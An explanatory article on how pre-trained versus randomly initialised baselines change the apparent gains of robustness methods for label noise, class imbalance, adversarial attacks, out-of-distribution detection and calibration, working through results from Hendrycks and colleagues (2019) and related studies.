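# Testing robustness methods on pre-trained networks: how the choice of baseline can change which method looks best

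## What is a baseline, and why do the starting weights matter?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Robustness research deals with cases where training goes badly because of problems with the data, such as wrong labels or images that someone has tampered with. Researchers usually test a robustness method by training one network with it and another without it, then comparing their error rates. The network trained without the method is the baseline.

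Both networks need starting weights, which can be random numbers or come from a network already trained on other data. The choice affects how many mistakes the baseline makes and what kind, and therefore how much is left for a method to fix. A method that greatly improves a network with random starting weights may do little for one with good starting weights, or even make it worse.

### Training one classifier in three ways

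Suppose a team wants a program that sorts photographs into ten classes, such as cats, frogs and trucks. The team has 50,000 labelled photographs, but many of the labels are wrong. This is common because careful labelling is expensive. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) explains that researchers sometimes use web searches or crowdsourcing instead, which introduce errors. For example, the public dataset CIFAR-10N pairs the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard test set for image classifiers, with labels from human annotators. In its noisiest version, 40.21% of the labels are wrong, according to *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024).

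The classifier has two parts. The backbone, which holds nearly all the weights, turns a photograph into a list of numbers called features. A small final layer turns the features into a score for each class.

Training from scratch means giving every weight a random value and then training on the 50,000 photographs alone. Each pass through them (an epoch) adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the given labels. This ordinary procedure is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It treats right and wrong labels alike, and a large network can fit any proportion of wrong ones. If training goes on long enough, the network fits the frog labelled "cat" as closely as it fits the real cats, and it makes more mistakes on new photographs.

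Pre-training is earlier training on other data or with another objective. It often uses ImageNet, whose standard version has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Self-supervised pre-training needs no labels because it gives the network a task such as filling in hidden patches of an image. Pre-training doesn't require extra images either. In *Pre-train to Gain* (2025), the network first trains on the noisy dataset's own images without their labels, then with the labels. Whoever does the pre-training can save the weights as a checkpoint for others to start from.

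To fine-tune the checkpoint, the team replaces its final layer with a new one that has ten outputs and random weights, then trains the whole network on its own photographs. This usually takes fewer epochs and smaller steps. For object detection, *DinoDental* (2026), a benchmark on dental images, cut the backbone's step size to a tenth. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, point out that fine-tuning and training from scratch minimise the same loss and differ only in their starting weights.

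Linear probing keeps the checkpoint's backbone unchanged and trains only the new final layer. This takes little computation because the team can extract each photograph's features once and store them, but the features cannot adapt to the task.

Wrong labels affect the three procedures differently. When Zhu and colleagues trained all of a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on CIFAR photographs, its accuracy fell as they added label errors. A linear classifier on pre-trained features lost very little accuracy. With features from DINOv2, a large self-supervised network, it reached 95.71% accuracy on the version of CIFAR-10N with 40% wrong labels, without any noise-handling method.

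Fine-tuning is an intermediate case. In *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Robustness Under Noisy Labels*, Ahn, Ko and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned four pre-trained networks on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, after flipping either 10% or 90% of the labels. The features of each class clustered more tightly than before when 10% were flipped, but the classes blended together when 90% were. These results come from two-dimensional plots of ten classes, which show the direction of the effect better than its size.

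### The robustness problems

Label noise, or label corruption, means that some of the training data has wrong labels, as in the running example. Class imbalance means that some classes have far fewer training examples than others, as when the team has 5,000 cats and 250 frogs. Networks tend to do badly on the rare classes.

The other problems arise after training. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered, within a set limit, to cause a mistake. A typical limit allows each colour value in each pixel to change by at most 4/255 of its range, which a person would hardly notice. In adversarial training, the network learns from such inputs, which are generated as it trains. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data a model is later used on. Kumar and colleagues describe a pre-trained ResNet-50 that, after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, scores 98% on new CIFAR-10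 images but 82% on STL, another collection of photographs.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means scoring inputs so that a threshold can separate ordinary ones from those that don't belong to the task at all, such as a chest X-ray given to the cat-and-truck classifier. Calibration is how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. Of the answers a well-calibrated classifier gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right.

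### Gain and interaction

Write *s* for the starting weights. The gain of a method from *s* is

G(*s*) = error without the method, starting from *s* − error with the method, starting from *s*.

A positive gain means that the method helps. "Error" can stand for whatever the problem calls for, such as mistakes on attacked images or the gap between confidence and accuracy, as long as lower is better. Both terms must use the same starting weights. The interaction is the difference between two gains:

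Interaction = G(pre-trained) − G(scratch).

Suppose the team with the mislabelled photographs tries a method that drops photographs with suspiciously high loss. The numbers here are invented. A network trained from scratch has an error of 30% without the method and 20% with it, so G(scratch) is 10 points. The pre-trained network, fine-tuned without the method, has an error of 15%. We can't infer from the result from scratch how the method would change that 15%.

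| What happens to the gain | Pre-trained error with the method | G(pre-trained) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| It persists | 5% | 10 | 0 |
| It shrinks | 11% | 4 | −6 |
| It vanishes | 15% | 0 | −10 |
| It changes sign | 18% | −3 | −13 |

The last row is the only one where accuracy gives the team a reason to drop the method. In the third row the method is just wasted effort, and in the second it may still be worth using. A gain can also grow, which makes the interaction positive. Whether a gain shrinks can depend on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a share of the errors. If the method had cut the pre-trained error from 15% to 10%, the gain would have been half as many points as from scratch, but the method would still have removed a third of the errors in both cases.

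The ranking of two methods can depend on the starting weights even when both methods help in both settings. If method A adds 10 points when training from scratch and 1 point when starting from pre-trained weights, while method B adds 6 and 4, researchers who train from scratch will recommend A, but a team that fine-tunes should pick B.

Gains shrink in this way in real experiments. *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training* (Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2020) measured the gain from self-training with three sets of starting weights. In self-training, a first network labels extra images and a second network learns from them along with the original data. It isn't a robustness method, but the gain is calculated the same way, as the score with the method minus the score without it. The networks were tested on object detection, which means finding and boxing the objects in a photograph, using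 a dataset called COCO. They were scored by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100, with higher being better. With a fifth of the training data, self-training added 3.4 points from random weights, 2.7 from an ImageNet checkpoint and 1.3 from a stronger checkpoint. With all the data, the gains were 1.3, 1.3 and 0.8. So the interaction for the ImageNet checkpoint was −0.7 with a fifth of the data and zero with all of it, though only the amount of data had changed.

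Readers can easily mistake the claim that pre-training alone beats a method applied from scratch for a claim about gains. In the invented example, pre-training alone does beat the method from scratch, with an error of 15% against 20%. This holds in every row of the table, including the one where the method lowers the pre-trained error by a further 10 points. The comparison changes both the starting weights and the method, so it can't show what the method would add to a pre-trained network.

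*Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness Against Label Noise* (2022) gives a real example. With 80% label noise on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, self-supervised pre-training alone outperformed every method in the comparison that didn't use it. Pre-training also consistently improved the results of three label-noise methods. This improvement isn't a gain in the sense used here either, because it comes from changing the starting weights while keeping the method fixed.

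### Why so many robustness papers trained from scratch

A study of label noise has to cover many noise levels, methods and datasets, and each combination needs its own trained network. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, observe that such a study can require hundreds of networks, and that most earlier work therefore used only small images. In their own experiments, a single result for one method on one dataset summarises 11 training runs.

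Some of the methods are slow as well. Ahn and colleagues timed ordinary training from scratch on CIFAR-100 at 109 minutes and UNICON, an elaborate label-noise method, at 676 minutes. Adversarial training is also slow because each training image needs its own attack. With the usual ten steps per attack, training takes about ten times as much computation, according to *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025).

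At the time, researchers mostly reserved pre-training for work with larger images, because ImageNet networks typically take images of 224 by 224 pixels and CIFAR images are only 32 by 32. Hendrycks and colleagues solved this by shrinking the ImageNet images to 32 by 32 and pre-training on those. CIFAR remains a standard benchmark. For example, *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) evaluates its method on CIFAR with a ResNet-34, a fairly small network.

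Training every method from scratch also makes a comparison fair, or at least look fair. If every method starts from random weights and sees the same 50,000 photographs, nobody can attribute a good result to extra data or a lucky choice of checkpoint. Researchers match other conditions for the same reason. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023), for example, limits a comparison to methods tested on 32-by-32 images "for a fair comparison". Training every method from scratch is a good way to measure G(scratch), but problems can arise when a reader applies the winning method to a pre-trained network. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* names three earlier benchmarks of adversarial robustness, all of which trained from scratch, and warns that findings in one setting need not hold in the other.

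### The 2018 case against pre-training

For a while there was also an argument, from He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, that the starting weights hardly mattered if training went on long enough. At the time, nearly everyone who built an object detector began with an ImageNet checkpoint. The three researchers instead trained standard detectors from random weights on COCO's 118,000 training images. Their only other changes were to use a form of normalisation (the rescaling of values inside the network) that works with small batches of images, and to train for longer.

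The benefit of pre-training depended on how long the detector was trained. On a usual fine-tuning schedule of 180,000 steps, a detector with a ResNet-50 backbone scored 36.8 AP from scratch and 40.3 with pre-training. At 540,000 steps, the scores were 41.3 and 41.1. A study that stopped at 180,000 steps would therefore have found a 3.5-point advantage for pre-training that disappears with longer training. He and colleagues considered the longer schedule fairer because the pre-trained network had already made about a hundred passes through ImageNet. By their count, the detector trained from scratch processed roughly 8.5 million images, counting repeats, against about 131 million for the pre-trained one. Since COCO images are much larger, the two totals are nearly equal in pixels.

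The result also held with much less data, up to a point:

| COCO training images | AP with pre-training | AP from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

Training from scratch kept up with pre-training on 10,000 COCO images but not on 3,500. It also fell short on PASCAL VOC, an older detection dataset with about 15,000 training images, scoring 77.6 against 82.7. For the smaller COCO sets, He and colleagues tuned the training settings for the pre-trained network and reused them for the one trained from scratch. This favored the pre-trained network, so ties are stronger evidence for training from scratch than they first appear, and its losses are slightly weaker evidence against it. Tuning separately at 1,000 images raised the from-scratch score to 5.4, which was still far behind. He and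 colleagues concluded that ImageNet pre-training speeds up learning but doesn't necessarily improve final accuracy unless the target dataset is very small.

Later work supported the 2018 result for label-based ImageNet pre-training, but not for pre-training in general. Zoph and colleagues found that an ImageNet checkpoint lowered the score by 1.0 when they used all of COCO and heavy data augmentation (random changes to the training images). *Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2021), written by a team that included all three 2018 authors, compared several checkpoints on a newer type of network. Random weights gave 50.7 AP and label-based ImageNet pre-training gave 49.3, but self-supervised pre-training that has the network reconstruct hidden parts of images gave 53.3. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reported 66.1 on COCO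 with a self-supervised backbone that was never fine-tuned, though its detector differs in too many ways for a direct comparison.

In 2018, He and colleagues showed that two networks could reach equal accuracy without any robustness method. But two baselines with the same error can still respond differently to the same method, so equal accuracy doesn't establish that the method would improve both equally. The experiments also didn't include deliberately corrupted labels or attacked images. A few months later, Hendrycks and colleagues responded with results from such tests, arguing that pre-training does more than save time.

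## What did the 2019 study that raised the problem find?

Hendrycks and colleagues accepted that a network trained from scratch can match a pre-trained one on clean test images. They argued that the two still differ in how they cope with wrong labels, rare classes, adversarial inputs and unfamiliar inputs, and in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. In experiments on all five, pre-training improved the average result each time. But they reported results for the same methods with and without pre-training only for label noise. In those experiments, one method that improved results when training from scratch made them worse after pre-training.

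### How the researchers corrupted the labels

The label-noise experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with some of the 50,000 training labels replaced at random. The probabilities form a corruption matrix, C, in which the entry C_ij is the chance that an image of true class *i* carries the label *j*. For K classes and a corruption strength *s* between 0 and 1,

C = (1 − *s*) I + *s* 11ᵀ / K,

where I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) and 11ᵀ is a matrix filled with ones. In words, each label stays as it is with probability 1 − *s*. Otherwise a class drawn evenly from all K takes its place. The draw sometimes lands on the true class, so the share of wrong labels is a little below *s*. At a strength of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a photograph of a cat has a 55% chance of the label "cat" and a 5% chance of each of the other nine. At a strength of 1, the labels carry no information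 at all.

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a separate network at each of 11 strengths (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1) and measured its error on correctly labelled test images. They then plotted error against strength, joined the points with straight lines and took the area underneath. If *e*₀ to *e*₁₀ are the 11 errors,

area = 0.1 × (*e*₀/2 + *e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*₉ + *e*₁₀/2).

Because the strengths run from 0 to 1, the area is the average error, in percent, over all noise levels. It can't be zero for a method without trustworthy labels, because at a strength of 1 such a method can only guess. Guessing gives about 90% error on CIFAR-10 and 99% on CIFAR-100, and that one point adds roughly 4.5 or 5 to the area. The area also doesn't show at which noise levels a method helps, so a method that lowers error under heavy noise but raises it under light noise could score the same as one that does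 nothing.

The network was a Wide ResNet with 40 layers, each twice the usual width. The researchers trained one version from scratch for 100 epochs. They pre-trained another to classify the shrunken ImageNet photographs, then fine-tuned all its weights for 10 epochs.

### Forward Correction and Gold Loss Correction

The study compared two ways of correcting for label noise. Forward Correction comes from Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*. It leaves the labels alone and instead distorts the network's predictions in the way that the noise distorted the labels. If the network gives class *j* the probability *p*_j, the loss for an image labelled *i* is

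−log Σ_j C_ji *p*_j.

Suppose that 30% of cats are mislabelled "dog" and all dogs are labelled correctly. For a photograph of a cat mislabelled "dog", the network predicts "cat" with 90% probability and "dog" with 10%. The ordinary loss is −log 0.1, or 2.3, which pushes the network hard towards the wrong answer. With the correction, the predicted probability of the *label* "dog" is 0.3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.37, so the loss is only about 1.0 and the network can keep predicting that the animal is a cat.

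Patrini and colleagues proved that, given enough data and a flexible enough network, minimising the corrected loss on noisy labels with the true matrix C leads to the same classifier as minimising the ordinary loss on clean labels. C is usually unknown in practice, so Forward estimates it by first training a network on the noisy labels with the ordinary loss. For each class, it finds an image that this network assigns to the class with very high confidence, assumes that the image belongs to that class, and uses the network's probabilities for the image as the class's row of the estimated matrix. It then trains a second network with the corrected loss.

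Forward's weakness is its estimate of the matrix, especially on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class. In one test, run once from random weights, Patrini and colleagues moved 60% of the CIFAR-100 labels to a neighbouring class. Forward reached 68.4% accuracy with the true matrix but 15.9% with the estimated one, slightly below the 17.1% of a network with no correction. So Forward could lower accuracy on this dataset even without pre-training.

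*Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2018) introduced Gold Loss Correction (GLC), which estimates the same matrix using a small set of labels known to be right. GLC too begins with an ordinary network trained on the noisy data. To fill in the row for cats, it averages that network's probabilities over all the trusted cat photographs, so the row no longer depends on a single image. GLC then trains a second network with the corrected loss on the untrusted photographs and the ordinary loss on the trusted ones. If 5% of the data is trusted, that is 2,500 photographs, or about 250 per class on CIFAR-10 and 25 on CIFAR-100. The trusted labels give GLC an advantage over Forward, but each method's gain when training from scratch can still be compared with its own gain after pre-training.

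### Working through the label-noise table

The errors below are the areas that Hendrycks and colleagues reported. The gains follow by subtraction.

| Dataset and method | Error from scratch | Gain from scratch | Error after pre-training | Gain after pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no correction | 28.7 | – | 15.9 | – |
| CIFAR-10, Forward | 25.5 | 3.2 | 15.7 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, GLC, 5% trusted | 14.0 | 14.7 | 7.2 | 8.7 |
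| CIFAR-10, GLC, 10% trusted | 11.5 | 17.2 | 6.4 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100, no correction | 55.4 | – | 39.1 | – |
| CIFAR-100, Forward | 52.6 | 2.8 | 42.8 | −3.7 |
| CIFAR-100, GLC, 5% trusted | 46.8 | 8.6 | 33.7 | 5.4 |
| CIFAR-100, GLC, 10% trusted | 38.9 | 16.5 | 28.4 | 10.7 |

The reversal is in the Forward row for CIFAR-100. Forward lowers the error from 55.4 to 52.6 when training from scratch but raises it from 39.1 to 42.8 after pre-training, an interaction of −6.5 points. A team that fine-tunes would therefore do better without it. On CIFAR-10, Forward still lowers the error after pre-training, but only from 15.9 to 15.7.

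GLC helps in every case and has the lowest error in all four columns, so the starting weights don't change which method comes first. On CIFAR-100, they do change the order of the bottom two options, which are the only ones in the table that a team without trusted labels can use.

Pre-training cuts the uncorrected error by 45% on CIFAR-10 and 29% on CIFAR-100. Adding it to GLC with 5% trusted data helps more than doubling the trusted data does. Longer training from scratch closed the gap with pre-training in object-detection experiments in 2018, but it doesn't work as a substitute here. When Hendrycks and colleagues corrupted labels with 60% probability and kept training, the test error eventually rose as the network memorised the wrong labels.

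### Gains in points and gains in proportion

All six interactions in the table are negative in percentage points, but not every gain shrinks as a share of the error. With 5% trusted data on CIFAR-10, GLC removes 14.7 of 28.7 points of error (51%) when the network is trained from scratch, and 8.7 of 15.9 points (55%) after pre-training.

Both figures are correct. A team deciding whether 2,500 trusted labels are worth the money probably cares about points, since those determine how many photographs the classifier will get wrong. Someone checking whether the correction still works might prefer the proportion. The two measures can also agree, as they do for the same method on CIFAR-100, where the gain shrinks from 8.6 points to 5.4 and from 16% to 14%.

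A change of sign doesn't have this problem. If the error is higher with a method than without it, it stays higher whether we compare the two by difference, ratio or logarithm. Forward's result on CIFAR-100 is therefore a loss on any scale that keeps errors in the same order. The result could still look different on another measure, such as the error at one noise level instead of the area over all of them.

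### Does the reversal support the paper's warning?

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that label-noise research should use pre-trained networks, "or else researchers may develop methods that are suboptimal". Their stated reason was that pre-training with no correction did better than Forward. On CIFAR-100, pre-training alone scored 39.1 and Forward from scratch scored 52.6 (lower is better), but that comparison changes the starting weights as well as the method. Only the comparison between the two pre-trained versions, 39.1 without Forward and 42.8 with it, can support the warning. On CIFAR-10, the pre-trained version with Forward did slightly better, so the direct evidence for the warning comes from one method on one dataset.

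Even that comparison changes the learning rate (the size of each training step) as well as the method. The uncorrected pre-trained network used a rate of 0.001, while the pre-trained networks with Forward or GLC used 0.01. The researchers said those runs needed a larger rate because the matrix corrections introduced variance. But larger steps move a network further from its pre-trained weights, and perhaps closer to fitting the wrong labels, so some of the 3.7-point loss could come from the learning rate alone. GLC improved on the baseline at the larger rate, so that rate doesn't rule out good results, though GLC also had trusted labels to learn from. An uncorrected run at 0.01 would have helped to separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the correction.

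The unequal rates are defensible if each version used the rate that suited it. In that case, 39.1 and 42.8 are what a practitioner would get from each recipe, and the practitioner should still skip Forward. But the reversal would then reflect the whole recipe, including the rate, and we can't say how much of it comes from the correction.

Chance is harder to assess, because the label-noise table gives no spread across repeated runs. Each figure combines 11 networks, so one unlucky run would move the area by only about a tenth of the amount its own error was off, but a poor choice of settings could shift all 11 at once. *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up with the same type of network and the same corruption matrix, gives some idea of how much settings matter. Its uncorrected network trained from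 scratch had an average error of 52.6 on CIFAR-100, against 55.4 in the earlier study. The follow-up took a plain average of the 11 errors instead of an area, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, the 2.8-point difference between the uncorrected baselines is as large as Forward's whole gain when training from scratch, and the reversal is only about a point larger.

Forward's results vary much more than that. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (2018) also used a 40-layer Wide ResNet and evenly spread noise, and there Forward cut the CIFAR-10 area from 31.9 to 9.1 when training from scratch. In the 2019 study, it cut the area from 28.7 to 25.5. The 2018 networks trained for 75 epochs instead of 100, and 5% of their training labels were always correct, although Forward had no information about which ones. It isn't clear that these differences explain the 16-point gap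 between the two results. If 9.1 is the fairer figure, Forward from scratch beats pre-training alone on CIFAR-10, contrary to the 2019 paper's claim. On CIFAR-100, the 2018 gain was small (48.8 to 47.7), much as in 2019, so the baseline for the reversal looks more typical.

Forward can also work on a pre-trained network. Patrini and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet on Clothing1M, a million clothing photographs with noisy labels, and Forward raised its accuracy from 68.94% to 69.84%. They worked out the matrix from 50,000 images with checked labels instead of using Forward's usual estimate.

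The results support the warning as Hendrycks and colleagues worded it, with "may". One reversal is enough to show that a gain in training from scratch might not carry over to pre-trained networks, but it doesn't show how often that happens. In this table, GLC was the best method both from scratch and with pre-training. Later label-noise studies, covered in the next section, tested many more methods.

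### The class-removal check

An obvious objection to all the pre-training results on CIFAR-10 is that the pre-trained network had already seen correct labels for the classes it was about to learn from corrupted ones, since ImageNet contains cats, trucks and dozens of breeds of dog. To test this, Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 and pre-trained on the rest.

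Pre-training still helped without the overlapping classes. The label-noise error with no correction method was 14.5, slightly better than the 15.9 with all the classes. In the class-imbalance experiments the error rose by 2.1 points. In the adversarial experiments, where the check used a smaller network than the main experiment, accuracy under attack fell by 1.04 points. These changes are small compared with the benefit of pre-training, so overlapping classes can't account for most of it. But the check covered only CIFAR-10, and its label-noise part used no correction method, so it doesn't address the reversal, which happened on CIFAR-100.

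Two further checks, again without any correction, varied the pre-training data and the network. Pre-training on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, gave errors of 19.3 on CIFAR-10 and 49.5 on CIFAR-100. Both were lower than with training from scratch, but the improvement on CIFAR-100 was 5.9 points, compared with 16.3 for ImageNet. With a different network, the All Convolutional Network, pre-training lowered the error from 23.7 to 14.8 on CIFAR-10 and from 46.5 to 41.0 on CIFAR-100. The error of a pre-trained baseline on CIFAR-100 can therefore be from 39 to nearly 50, depending on the checkpoint and the network. Whether Forward would have lowered or raised the error of those other baselines is unknown.

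### Adversarial attacks

In the adversarial experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues set the attack limit at 8/255. They used a larger Wide ResNet, with 28 layers and ten times the usual width, and trained it from scratch for 100 epochs against ten-step attacks. They compared it with a network adversarially trained on the shrunken ImageNet photographs and then adversarially fine-tuned on CIFAR for five epochs. The test attacks took 20 steps.

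| Training | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, under attack | CIFAR-100, clean accuracy | CIFAR-100, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from scratch | 96.0 | 0.0 | 81.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, from scratch | 87.3 | 45.8 | 59.1 | 24.3 |
| Adversarial, after adversarial pre-training | 87.1 | 57.4 | 59.2 | 33.5 |

The bottom two rows have almost the same clean accuracy but differ by 11.6 and 9.2 points under attack. This was the researchers' clearest reply to the argument that pre-training only saves time. Neither ordinary pre-training nor pre-training against targeted attacks, which aim for one specific wrong answer, gave substantial robustness. With the type of pre-training that did, adversarially training only the final layer was enough to reach 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100.

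The pre-trained network's advantage shrinks less under stronger attacks than it does against a stronger baseline. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and counts the network as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. AutoAttack lowered the pre-trained network's accuracy to 54.92% on CIFAR-10 and 28.42% on CIFAR-100. A well-known network trained adversarially from scratch fell to 44.04% on CIFAR-10, so the gap there remained about 11 points.

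But Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that when a network is adversarially trained from scratch, its accuracy under attack peaks partway through training and then falls. In one of their CIFAR-10 runs, it fell from a peak of 56.8% to 48.6% at the end. When they kept the best version of a 28-layer network like the one in the 2019 study, its accuracy under a 20-step attack was 57.7%, about the same as the pre-trained network's 57.4%. They chose that version by its test results, which inflates its score, but on a smaller network they found that choosing with 1,000 held-out training images lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. Under AutoAttack, their early-stopped network scored 53.42%, slightly below the pre-trained network despite being larger. Most of the 11.6 points on CIFAR-10 may therefore be due to training the scratch baseline for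 too long.

The 2019 study tried only one defence after pre-training, so neither its original table nor the re-tests can show a reversal in the ranking of defences. Its network, once the top performer, now ranks 60th of 99 for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The leader scores 73.71% and was trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images.

### Class imbalance

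To imitate rare classes, Hendrycks and colleagues cut the training sets so that the largest CIFAR-10 class had 5,000 images and the smallest had 250. For CIFAR-100 the limits were 500 and 25. They repeated this for seven patterns of class sizes and tested three standard remedies. Cost-sensitive training gives mistakes on rare classes more weight in the loss. Oversampling repeats the rare images. SMOTE creates new rare examples by blending existing ones from the same class. These are the error rates for the pattern on which ordinary training did worst:

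| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from scratch | 23.7 | 69.7 |
| Cost-sensitive, from scratch | 22.6 | 67.6 |
| Oversampling, from scratch | 21.0 | 62.4 |
| SMOTE, from scratch | 19.7 | 57.4 |
| Pre-training, no special method | 8.0 | 37.8 |

Pre-training beat every remedy for all seven patterns, and much of its advantage came from the rare classes. The CIFAR-10 error on rare classes was 8.8% with pre-training and 21.7% with SMOTE.

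The table reports SMOTE, oversampling and cost-sensitive training only with random starting weights. It gives G(scratch) for each remedy but no G(pre-trained), so it cannot show a reversal. We can't tell from these results whether adding SMOTE to pre-training would have lowered the 8.0% further, left it unchanged or raised it.

### Unfamiliar inputs and calibration

The last experiments tested how well a classifier's confidence identifies unfamiliar images (OOD detection) and how closely it matches the classifier's accuracy (calibration). For OOD detection, the researchers scored each image by the classifier's highest class probability and treated low scores as a sign of an unfamiliar input. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a lower score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, which is 50% for random guessing. A second measure, AUPR, summarises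 what share of the flagged images are unfamiliar as the detector flags more of them. They reported calibration error both as a root mean square (RMS), which gives large errors extra weight, and as a mean absolute difference (MAD).

The study used Tiny ImageNet as well as the CIFAR datasets. Tiny ImageNet has 200 ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels, and the study left those classes out of the pre-training. Each table cell gives the result of training from scratch, then the result after pre-training.

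| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 91.5 → 94.5 | 69.4 → 83.1 | 71.8 → 73.9 |
| AUPR (higher is better) | 63.4 → 73.5 | 29.7 → 52.7 | 30.8 → 31.0 |
| RMS calibration error (lower is better) | 6.4 → 2.9 | 13.3 → 3.6 | 8.5 → 4.2 |
| MAD calibration error (lower is better) | 2.9 → 1.2 | 10.3 → 2.5 | 7.0 → 2.9 |

The OOD averages, each over five runs, combine results that vary a lot between the eight sets of unfamiliar images. The 13.7-point rise in AUROC on CIFAR-100 comes mostly from two sets of synthetic random noise, where the score rises from about 50% to above 96%. Over the other six sets, the average rise is only 2.6 points. On scene photographs it is 0.5 points, and on CIFAR-10 images the score falls slightly. On Tiny ImageNet, the AUROC falls for four of the eight sets, and without one set of random noise the average improvement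 disappears. The researchers described the improvement as consistent, which is true only of the averages in the table. They used only one way of scoring images, so they had no ranking of detectors that could change.

The calibration results are more even, with pre-training at least halving the RMS error on every dataset. Pre-training on Places365 gave an RMS error of 3.1 on CIFAR-10, close to the 2.9 from pre-training on ImageNet. The researchers also tried temperature tuning, an existing calibration method that divides the classifier's scores by a constant chosen on held-out data. It lowered the RMS error of the pre-trained Tiny ImageNet network from 4.15 to 3.55, so it still helped after pre-training. They gave no matching figure for a network trained from scratch, so it is unknown whether pre-training changes how much temperature tuning helps.

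## Do methods for noisy labels and rare classes still help pre-trained networks?

In the 2019 study, Forward Correction lowered the CIFAR-100 error of a network trained from scratch but raised the error of a pre-trained one. Researchers have since tried more than a dozen other label-noise methods on pre-trained networks, and most help under some conditions. The gains are large when the noise is artificial and either very heavy or concentrated on particular confusions, such as cats that are always labelled "dog". They are usually small, and sometimes negative, when the wrong labels are spread evenly or come from a real labelling process. The size of the gain also depends heavily on whether the plain baseline stops training before it memorises the wrong labels.

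### Four families of method

Networks tend to fit correct labels before they memorise wrong ones, so early in training the mislabelled images usually have the highest losses. Sample selection therefore trains only on low-loss images. In Co-teaching, a well-known version, two networks train simultaneously, and each selects the images used to train the other. Co-teaching requires a rough estimate of the share of labels that are wrong.

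Semi-supervised relabelling also sorts images by loss, but it keeps the images with suspect labels. DivideMix, for example, replaces them with labels predicted by the networks. Loss-correction methods, such as Forward and GLC, adjust the loss for the pattern of label errors. Newer versions such as VolMinNet estimate that pattern without relying on a few images of known class.

Robust losses limit how much any single label can influence the network. Generalised cross-entropy (GCE) replaces the usual loss, −log *p*, with

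(1 − *p*^*q*) / *q*,

where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the label and *q* is a constant between 0 and 1. This multiplies each image's pull on the weights by *p*^*q*. Suppose *q* is 0.7 and the network thinks there is a 1% chance that a frog labelled "cat" is a cat. The image then pulls with only 4% of its usual strength, while an image whose label has a probability of 90% keeps 93%. The drawback is that a correct label on a difficult image loses its influence too.

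### Stopping the baseline in time

Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg (2026), in *LiNC*, measured the same networks at their best and last epochs. They took an image network pre-trained on ImageNet, froze everything except its last block and final layer, and trained it for 70 epochs on ten sets of medical images. Their method gives each image a trust value, which starts at 1 and falls if the network gives the label a lower probability than its uncertainty would predict. As trust falls, the network learns less from the label and more from its own prediction. After ten epochs, the method relabels the least trusted group.

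These are the accuracies on four of the ten datasets when half the labels were wrong:

| Dataset | Plain, best epoch | LiNC, best epoch | Plain, last epoch | LiNC, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (tissue slides) | 94.9 | 94.9 | 50.6 | 80.3 |
| BloodMNIST (blood cells) | 96.7 | 97.4 | 70.9 | 97.4 |
| DermaMNIST (skin lesions) | 75.3 | 79.3 | 56.5 | 79.3 |
| BreastMNIST (ultrasound) | 76.4 | 81.7 | 71.5 | 79.1 |

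Over all ten datasets, LiNC's average gain is 21 points at the last epoch but only 2 at the best epoch. On six of the datasets, the best-epoch gain is under 1 point, and on one of those six it is slightly negative. LiNC helps on these six almost entirely by protecting against training for too long.

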